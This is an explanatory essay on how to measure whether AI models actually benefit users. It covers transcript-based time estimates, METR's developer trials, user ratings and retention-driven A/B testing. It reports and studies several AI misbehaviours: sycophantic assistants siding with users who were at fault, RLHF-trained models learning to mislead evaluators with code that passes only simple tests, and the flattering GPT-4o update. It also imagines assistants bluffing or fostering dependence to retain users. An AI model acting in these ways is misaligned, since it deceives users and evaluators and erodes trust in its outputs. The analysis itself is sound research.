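Measuring time saved seems easier than measuring loneliness, because a transcript contains the task itself. Someone can read it and estimate how long the job would have taken by hand. Anthropic has Claude make that estimate, and compares it with how long Claude and the person took together:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

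Anthropic analysed 100,000 conversations and estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes without Claude and took about 80% less time with it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*. The estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. It also has to be adjusted for answers that were no good. In January 2026 Anthropic looked at how often Claude succeeded at different tasks and cut its forecast of the productivity gain roughly in half, The Decoder reports.

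This method substitutes a model's guess for the missing Y(0). The guess's accuracy depends on details that are easiest to see in a smaller test. Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, published such a test in February 2026. It used 5,305 transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

One model summarised what the agent had done in each transcript and kept the agent's code changes. A second model used these to judge which of the person's requests had succeeded and to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful work. Deng instructed it to count no time for failed requests, abandoned work or fixing silly bugs that the agent had introduced. To measure the time spent, she counted the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed a message. Each window counted once, even if the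 person had several agents running. If the model estimated 12 hours of unaided work and the person had typed in 18 windows, or three hours, that day's factor was four.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others mostly ran one. Deng calls the results a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the agent made her colleagues, and thinks the true figures are substantially lower.

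Part of the reason is that the model's time estimates tended to be too high. Deng compared them with 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and in most cases longer. METR's staff specialise in the work they do, so they would have finished it faster than the generic engineer whose time the model was estimating. The denominator is probably too low, which also inflates the ratio, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing isn't counted.

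Even an accurate factor would apply only to the work that people gave the agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with the agent, at a factor of four, and four hours in meetings. Without the agent, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5. She also points out that METR's own earlier trial may have understated the benefit, because its developers worked on one issue at a time and so could not gain much from running several agents at once.

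Epoch AI, a research group, applied a version of the method to the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models estimated how many hours each merged pull request would have taken one engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days, compared with 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure represents only about two of 101 working days. In the third quarter of 2025, the share was 0.7% of 422 days, so the rise looks steeper when measured from then.

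Nobody can write code by hand for more than 24 hours in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, those contributors must have had help. But the three models' estimates often differed in size. For the median pull request, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on time saved and says they are not causal evidence. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

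### Work that nobody would have done by hand

That last problem remains even if every time estimate is perfect. Suppose a researcher wants a small program that colours her team's calendar by project. Writing it herself would take 40 hours, and she would never have spent more than two on it, so she never wrote it. With a coding agent, she makes it in one hour.

The program would have taken the user 40 hours to write by hand and took her one hour with the agent, so the time savings factor calculated from the transcript is 40. But the program is worth only two hours of her time. If she spends the other seven hours of her day on ordinary work that the agent doesn't affect, she ends the day with nine hours' worth of value instead of eight, a gain of 12.5%. Doing everything by hand would have taken 47 hours, so the factor for the whole day is 47 ÷ 8, or about 5.9. If the program would have taken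 400 hours to write by hand, the transcript's factor would be 400 and the real gain would still be 12.5%.

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, May 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, and that are worth much less than the time they would have taken before AI. Such tasks may be common. One of Deng's colleagues reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time for that person's sample.

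The post separates three quantities that people confuse when they talk about productivity. The first is how much AI speeds up the tasks that filled a person's day before AI, which METR calls the old tasks. The second is how much longer the tasks that fill the day now would take without AI. The third is how much more value the person produces with AI, which is usually what an employer or a user wants to know. If people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each task, the third quantity lies between the first two.

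METR illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, both before and after AI arrives. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI doubles the speed of pull requests but does not change the speed of documents. The old day's work now takes 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of eight, which is 33% faster. The new day's work, four documents and eight pull requests, would have taken 12 hours without AI, 50% more than the eight it takes with AI. If value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as METR supposes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

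The gap widens as the speed-up grows. In METR's second example a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Speed-up on pull requests | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 times | +67% | +124% | +200% |

Transcripts contain only new tasks, and only those for which people chose to use AI, so they tend to give figures even higher than those in the right-hand column. A fixed list of jobs, drawn up before anyone knows which ones will get AI help, gives figures closer to those in the left-hand column, which tend to be too low. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this ordering under stated assumptions and show that new-task figures can overstate the gain by an arbitrarily large factor. They suggest that this partly explains why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national statistics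 show modest growth. METR warns that the ordering can reverse if people misjudge where AI helps them.

The same problem affects Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy. By METR's account, the company's economists took the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11% by wages, and combined it with the fivefold speed-up. This gave a productivity gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or a little over 17%. But the 11% covers broad categories in a US government catalogue of job tasks, such as translating written material, while the fivefold figure covers only the particular requests people brought to Claude. A translator who gives Claude the easy paragraphs and does the rest by hand has not become five times faster at translation. METR thinks the 17% is probably too high for this reason.

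### Control groups made from people who did not adopt

Researchers can estimate the unaided outcome from people who went without the assistant, rather than having a model predict it, and try to correct for how those people differ from users. In early 2026 Microsoft gave its engineers access to two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January with a group built from engineers who never used either.

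The researchers divided the non-users into ten random groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of records from before the rollout to estimate how the adopters' output moved with that of the ten groups. They then used the model and the groups' output over the next 115 days to predict what the adopters would have merged without the agents. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain had not clearly faded by the end of April.

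Comparing each group with its own past is much better than comparing the two groups' totals, because engineers who already merged a lot of code were more likely to try Copilot CLI. Company-wide holidays and deadlines largely cancel out because they affect both groups. The researchers also ran the analysis on a pretend rollout in October 2025, when there should have been no effect, and got −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. That is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough that there could still be a bias of several points.

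The method can't remove the effect of anything that happened only to the adopters in January, such as the start of a big project that gave them both more code to write and a reason to try a new tool. The control group may also bias the comparison, because it consists of people who never used the agents, and they could be identified only at the end of the period. An engineer who goes on long leave in February, or moves into a job with less programming, merges fewer pull requests and also has little reason to try an agent. Such people would end up in the control group and make the adopters look better. A pretend rollout in October would probably not reveal this bias, because the departures come after January.

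Some of the 24% may therefore be due to selection, though it would be surprising if all of it were. The number of merged pull requests is also only a proxy for how much good the extra code did, and it goes up if engineers split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers acknowledge the measure's limits and that they work for a company that sells one of the two agents.

Blank and colleagues had a harder problem, because households don't all adopt ChatGPT at once. Schubert, one of the three, explains the difficulty in Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the effect of unemployment would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

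Their data came from the measurement company Comscore, which recorded browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. For each household, they calculated what share of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose functions a chatbot could later take over. Households with a larger share were more likely to adopt ChatGPT. The control group consists of households with similar demographics whose earlier browsing habits gave them less reason to adopt. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. It partly substitutes for random assignment, provided that it affects the outcome only by changing who adopts.

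They estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied time on leisure sites by roughly 4.5 (an increase of about 150 log points) and left time on productive sites unchanged. The leisure estimate calls for caution because it is scaled up from a small difference between households. A household one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. An effect of 150 log points among adopters therefore implies a difference of 150 × 0.025 = 3.75 log points, or just under 4%, between households one standard deviation apart. The method divides that difference by 0.025, which multiplies it by 40. If something other than ChatGPT caused even a 1% difference in leisure browsing, it would appear in the result as an increase of nearly 50%.

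For example, a household with a student in 2021 would have spent many hours on educational sites, which a chatbot can partly replace. By 2024 the student might have graduated, and the household would spend less of its time online studying, whether or not it used ChatGPT. The researchers control for the broad mix of each household's earlier browsing, which should remove some of this bias, but they can't show that it removes all of it.

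Their most quoted result, that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, rests less directly on the data, because the browsing records contain time but no output. They infer the efficiency gain from the extra leisure time using a model of how people divide their time, reasoning that people who browse more in total would normally do at least a little more productive browsing too. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* points out that the records also leave out smartphones. The inference that people are better off holds only if they are glad of the extra hours on social media and streaming sites.

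### When observational studies agree with trials

Medicine has checked studies without random assignment against trials for longer than any other field, and the two agree more closely there than in advertising. In a 2014 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Anglemyer, Horvath and Bero pooled earlier comparisons of the two kinds of study. On average, their estimates differed by about 8%, which was too little to distinguish from no difference. An average can hide disagreements that cancel out, so a 2023 project by Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues is more informative. They used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials, and their results had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' results. For the 16 trials they could imitate closely, the correlation was 0.93.

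These results are a good reason not to dismiss every study that lacks random assignment. They may also help explain why similar methods failed at Facebook. A doctor's reasons for prescribing a drug, such as age, diagnosis and earlier treatments, are often in the patient's records. A well-designed drug study can compare people who started one drug with people who started another for the same illness, so everyone in it was ill enough to need treatment. Hospitals and insurers record heart attacks whichever drug the patient took. But Facebook did not keep the details of the auctions that decided who saw an ad. An AI company usually has no record of why someone opened an assistant, or of what happened to the people who didn't.

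An observational study of an assistant is more trustworthy the more closely it resembles the medical case. It should measure outcomes using a source other than the chat log, so that it includes people who never opened the assistant. It should choose its comparison group using only what was known at the start, which the Microsoft study did not quite do. Most importantly, access should depend on something other than the user's need. A waiting list, a shortage of licences or an outage may meet this condition. For example, two large divisions at Microsoft received broad access to Claude Code through a managed programme. Comparing everyone in those divisions with everyone in similar ones would avoid selecting people by whether they chose to open the tool, although the divisions would need to have had similar trends in output beforehand.

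Large effects are also more credible, because only a large bias could produce the same result. A tenfold saving on a task that people did regularly before AI is unlikely to be entirely due to selection, whereas a 5% improvement in wellbeing easily could be. The most direct check is to run the observational method alongside an experiment and compare the results, as Gordon and colleagues did with Facebook's ads. Deng lists this as a next step for transcripts. If several trials showed that a fourfold speed-up estimated from transcripts usually meant a real speed-up of, say, 1.5 times, a company could learn something useful from its own logs.

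## Do users' ratings and own estimates track the real benefit?

When usage records can't show whether an assistant helped, a company can ask the users, who know what they wanted and sometimes know what came of it. Companies usually ask users to give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers, or estimate how much the assistant helped. Users have different information when making each of these judgements.

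The woman contesting a parking fine can see whether the assistant's letter reads well and makes the points she had in mind, but she rates it before the council has replied and with no other letter to compare it with. If the assistant shows her two drafts, her choice shows only which one she likes more, not whether either is better than a letter she would have written herself.

How much the assistant helped is the hardest thing for a user to estimate. To say that it saved her an hour, she has to guess the unobserved Y(0), which here is the time she would have spent without it.

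### What sixteen developers thought they had gained

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that compared such estimates with measured times. The 16 participants had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

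Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI but could still use a search engine. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging about two hours each. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not add small jobs that were worth doing only with AI.

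Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval that METR puts at 2% to 39%. A straight comparison of average times gives 34%, but the tasks that drew AI happened to be somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, and the proportional change in time is e^β − 1. A β of about 0.17 means a 19% increase in time. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so using AI can't have influenced the forecasts.

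Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 19%. Outside experts who had read a description of the trial did no better. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general, but they misjudged how long their work would have taken without AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They also knew how long their work had taken. The 19% slowdown is based on the times they reported when they finished each task, and on tasks with usable screen recordings, the recorded times gave almost the same result.

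### Why AI slowed them down, and why they didn't notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to contribute. The projects were big and complicated, and the assistant sometimes edited the wrong parts. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay to keep older software working. Its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One developer spent at least an hour on a problem with AI before discarding everything and solving it by hand.

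The fifth cause was over-optimism. On the tasks that allowed AI, developers could have stopped using it if they noticed it was wasting time, but they expected it to help and kept using it. The trial was too small to measure how much each cause contributed.

It is less clear why the developers still misjudged the effect after finishing the tasks. Each had done only about 15 tasks, ranging from minutes to hours, and none of them twice. A 19% difference would be hard to notice among tasks that vary so much in length. Their estimate afterwards was also close to their forecast, so they may have kept their original expectation.

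They may also have mistaken ease for speed. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it waiting, reading the assistant's output or doing nothing visible. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that they did so only because they mistakenly believed it saved time. If AI made the work more pleasant, the developers did benefit, though not through the time saving they reported.

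In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) calls people's poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself. The interval for the slowdown extends down to 2%, but even if that were the true figure, the developers' estimate of a 20% saving would be 22 points too favourable.

The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March, before agents that can complete a whole task unaided were widely used. METR thinks AI probably speeds such developers up more now, although its late-2025 trial could not reliably measure by how much. The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to current assistants. Even if AI now saves more time, developers may not judge its effect any more accurately.

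### People can also underestimate the benefit

An older trial suggests that people don't always exaggerate by a similar amount, which would mean that an analyst can't correct their estimates by subtracting a constant. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes how researchers hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022, gave them all the same task and gave a random group access to an early version of GitHub Copilot. The group with Copilot worked 56% faster, with an interval from 21% to 89%, but participants estimated the gain at only about 35% on average, according to Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*.

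Participants wrote a simple web server, a task that needs no knowledge of a particular project and appears many times in an assistant's training data. This helps explain why the results were so much better than in METR's trial. Participants did the task only once, so those with Copilot had no unaided attempt to compare it with.

Estimates that are too high or too low could still help a company decide who should have a tool, provided the people who report the largest gains have really gained the most. Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians using AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The scribes seemed to save a little time, as heavier use was associated with modestly shorter documentation time. Of the physicians, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but those who thought so were no more likely to have a measured saving.

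### What technical workers reported in 2026

METR has continued to ask people for estimates, with more careful questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about their speed and, in three ways, about the value of their work. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

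These questions produced the medians mentioned earlier, 1.4 to 2 times for value and 3 times for speed. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates because of low-value Cadillac tasks. On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated past and future value, and the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR gives several reasons for caution. People who say they would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half as much value in one month without it, but answers to the two questions differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it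 could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. One of the others seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had raised the quantity of work more than its value.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favors the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

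None of this shows that the reported gains are wrong, and METR finds averages of this size plausible. But the survey had no group working without AI. When METR published it, its own trial of 16 developers was the only study it knew of that had compared people's estimates with a field experiment on the same people and outcome.

### When people prefer advice that flatters them

Rating an answer avoids some of these difficulties because the user doesn't have to imagine working without the assistant. But the user does have to recognise a good answer, which is difficult when the answer is about their own conduct. Assistants tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with people or flatter them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how this affects people's judgement and the ratings they give in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

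Across 11 models available in 2025, assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with one of two versions of an assistant, assigned at random. Both versions were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,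 2025, preprint).

The table shows the difference in answers between people who got the flattering version and people who got the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
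| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. People trusted the flattering reply more and often described it as objective or fair.

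In the imagined disputes, most Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. If their verdict is a reasonable standard, participants gave higher ratings to the advice that was wrong about the dispute, and that advice left them less willing to put things right. A company choosing between the two versions by rating would have chosen the one with the wrong advice.

The live chat results are harder to interpret because the researchers had no independent judgment of who was at fault in each conflict, and they instructed the disapproving assistant to condemn the user whatever the story. Some users may have been in the right, and for them apologizing would not have been the better outcome.

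The comparison also limits what the experiments can show about harm. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin points out that the experiments don't compare the flattering assistant with whatever people would otherwise have turned to, which researchers may not yet know. He thinks people might plausibly talk to a friend or spouse, or brood alone, but would be unlikely to turn to an adviser instructed to condemn them. Friends may also take sides, perhaps more than chatbots do. The experiments didn't include a neutral version either, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The experiments therefore can't show whether a flattering assistant leaves people worse off than no assistant, but they do show that ratings can favour the worse of two answers.

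Users' ratings of an answer may also have little to do with its influence on them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI had written the same reply. Participants rated its quality about 0.6 points higher when they believed a person had written it, but the flattery changed their views of the dispute by about the same amount in either case.

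### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do shortly after reading the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and university researchers, looked for signs of what people did next. It used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", which means that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

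The researchers ran the same analysis on conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some of these conversations also contained signs that the user had acted on what Claude said. For example, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements had a below-average share of positive ratings. But people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

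That exception makes sense. A person who sends a hurtful message quickly learns from the reply that it was a mistake, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory with an assistant's help has no reason to mark the answer down, because it still looks correct. Even a rating given much later will reflect the mistake only if the user has discovered it by then.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Anthropic compared different conversations, so it didn't observe the same people changing their minds. People choose whether to leave a rating, and they are more likely to leave one when an answer is very good or very bad. The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Many people who regret sending a message will never tell the assistant, so the real number of regretted actions could be higher.

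### What happens when approval trains the assistant

Mistaken ratings may lead a company to misjudge how good its assistant is. If the company also trains the assistant on those ratings, the mistakes can change how it behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the assistant can learn to give it.

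Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is right half the time, and that raters approve of 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

Training then raises approval to 70%. The assistant might now be right 75% of the time, with raters still approving of 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%). Or it might still be right half the time but have become more convincing when wrong, so that raters approve of 60% of its wrong answers (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%). The developer sees the same rise in approval in both cases.

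In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed that training a model on human feedback can raise people's approval of its work without improving the work, even if nobody intends this. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. After training, approval of programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers about the passages that they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

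The programming experiment shows how this happened. In a pilot, evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write tangled code that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied even more on simple tests, which it also passed. When the researchers used the same training method but rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the fault was in the reward.

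Those models were small and are now old, and the evaluators were short of time. Later evidence from larger assistants supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that developers had trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. It sometimes scored the more disempowering of two answers higher, and didn't reliably discourage such answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues think that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably made assistants more sycophantic, but their experiments didn't test this.

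They also argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users like it, which seems too strong. OpenAI withdrew its update, and Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Developers now also train on material generated from written principles, which doesn't depend on whether a user enjoyed an answer. But human feedback is still central to training, according to Sharma and colleagues, so developers have to keep correcting for what people like to hear.

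### Where a user's judgement is worth having

Ratings cost almost nothing, and a company can collect them on every kind of task, including many that nobody will ever study in a trial. METR argues similarly that surveys are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies. An estimate with a known weakness can be better than none, as long as nobody treats it as a measured effect.

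Users also know what they wanted from the assistant. An outside judge might mark a cover letter down for being too short when the applicant wanted a short one. METR's trial measured time, but a developer who would happily spend 19% longer on a task to find it less tiring could reasonably call the tool a success. That developer's rating would include a benefit that the time measure left out.

Ratings are most reliable when the user can check the result immediately. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether the column adds up, so a thumbs-up reflects whether the formula worked. If they try formulas from two assistants, their choice between them is good evidence of which assistant did better. Users have much less evidence for judging a medical explanation, a contract or advice about a marriage, where a wrong answer can read as well as a right one.

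Even if a user correctly reports that the printer works, the company doesn't know whether they would have fixed it without the assistant. A better question for the woman with the parking fine would be whether the council had cancelled it, asked a month later, rather than how helpful her letter was. She would know the answer without having to imagine anything, and the company could ask the same question of people who had contested a fine without the assistant.

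## What do engagement and retention measure?

A company can also learn from users by watching what they do instead of asking them. Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes or active days. Retention is whether they come back the next day, week or month. Both are easy to count, and neither requires the user to guess what would have happened without the assistant. A return visit also has an advantage over a rating because the user has had some time to find out how the last answer turned out.

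### How companies test one version against another

A developer with a new version of an assistant can A/B test it against the old one. If the new version has better numbers after some days or weeks, the developer releases it to everyone. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, know about such tests. Platforms with over ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

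Companies have good reason to test so much. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Companies also avoid selection bias in these tests because they assign users to versions at random.

A test of version B against version A estimates Y(B) − Y(A), but the benefit of having the assistant at all is Y(B) − Y(0), where Y(0) is the outcome without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people finish 60% of some kind of task unaided, 50% with version A and 55% with version B. The test would show version B ahead by five points, even though its users finish five points less than they would unaided.

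Adding a third group with no assistant would fix this if the company measured finished tasks. It wouldn't help if the company measured messages or any other form of use, because people without the assistant always have a count of zero.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. Those users made over 10% more distinct queries per person, and revenue per person rose by over 30%. Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, explain that people whose first search fails have to search again, and that ads look more relevant beside bad results, so people click on them more. Bing's top goals at the time included its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and the bug greatly improved short-term measures of both.

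To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of search queries is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenter decides how many users are in each group, so the number of users can't distinguish a good version from a bad one. Queries per session should fall when search improves, provided that people still find what they wanted, but it can also fall because they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues want to raise sessions per user, because they assume that satisfied people come back more often.

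Some invented numbers show why the split matters. A user who has ten sessions a month with two queries in each makes 20 queries. If the bug raises this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the user later loses patience and cuts back to nine sessions, the total drops to 19.8. An analyst who looked only at total queries would see a 10% gain early on and a 1% loss later.

The number of messages a person sends to an assistant is ambiguous in the same way. Someone may send five messages because the conversation is going well, or because the assistant misunderstood the first four.

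### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The standard pre-release tests generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, which covered ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process that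 could have confirmed this. It released the model on the basis of the test results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test results also included retention, according to a New York Times investigation. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that users were more likely to come back daily to the winning version. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI states that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it.

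So a measure much like the one Kohavi and colleagues recommend favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. The complaints came from the most vocal users, and nobody knows whether the rest would have tired of the flattery in a month or grown attached to it. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

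OpenAI said it would now hold back a model over problems with its behaviour even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes try new versions on volunteers first. These changes make it more likely that someone will catch a flattering model, but they don't measure whether ChatGPT leaves people better off.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". That is a good outcome measure, though the post doesn't explain how OpenAI would find out whether users had done so. OpenAI also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

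Commercial pressure favours the measure that is easier to count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) doubts that OpenAI can keep its pledge not to optimise for time spent once it earns money from ads, and notes that outsiders would find it hard to check. More daily users could mean that more people are getting help, but the target counts users whether or not they are helped.

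### How selecting updates can change an assistant

Choosing updates by retention can make an assistant worse at helping people even if nobody trains it to hold their attention. Almost any change to a model or its standing instructions has side effects on how it talks. If a company ships only the updates that raise retention, it also keeps whichever side effects raised retention.

Suppose each update makes an assistant one step more or less helpful and one step more or less flattering, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose also that helpfulness and flattery increase retention equally. Out of 100 updates, about 25 raise both and increase retention, 25 lower both and reduce it, and 50 raise one and lower the other, so retention doesn't change. If the company tests each update and ships only the 25 that increase retention, its assistant becomes 25 steps more helpful but also, unintentionally,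 25 steps more flattering.

Flattery is only one way an assistant can retain users without helping them. It might also bluff when it doesn't know something, so that the user doesn't try a competitor, or add a tempting follow-up question to an already complete answer. It might encourage a lonely user to treat it as a friend, or recommend its own paid plan to a user who needs a feature that a competitor offers for free.

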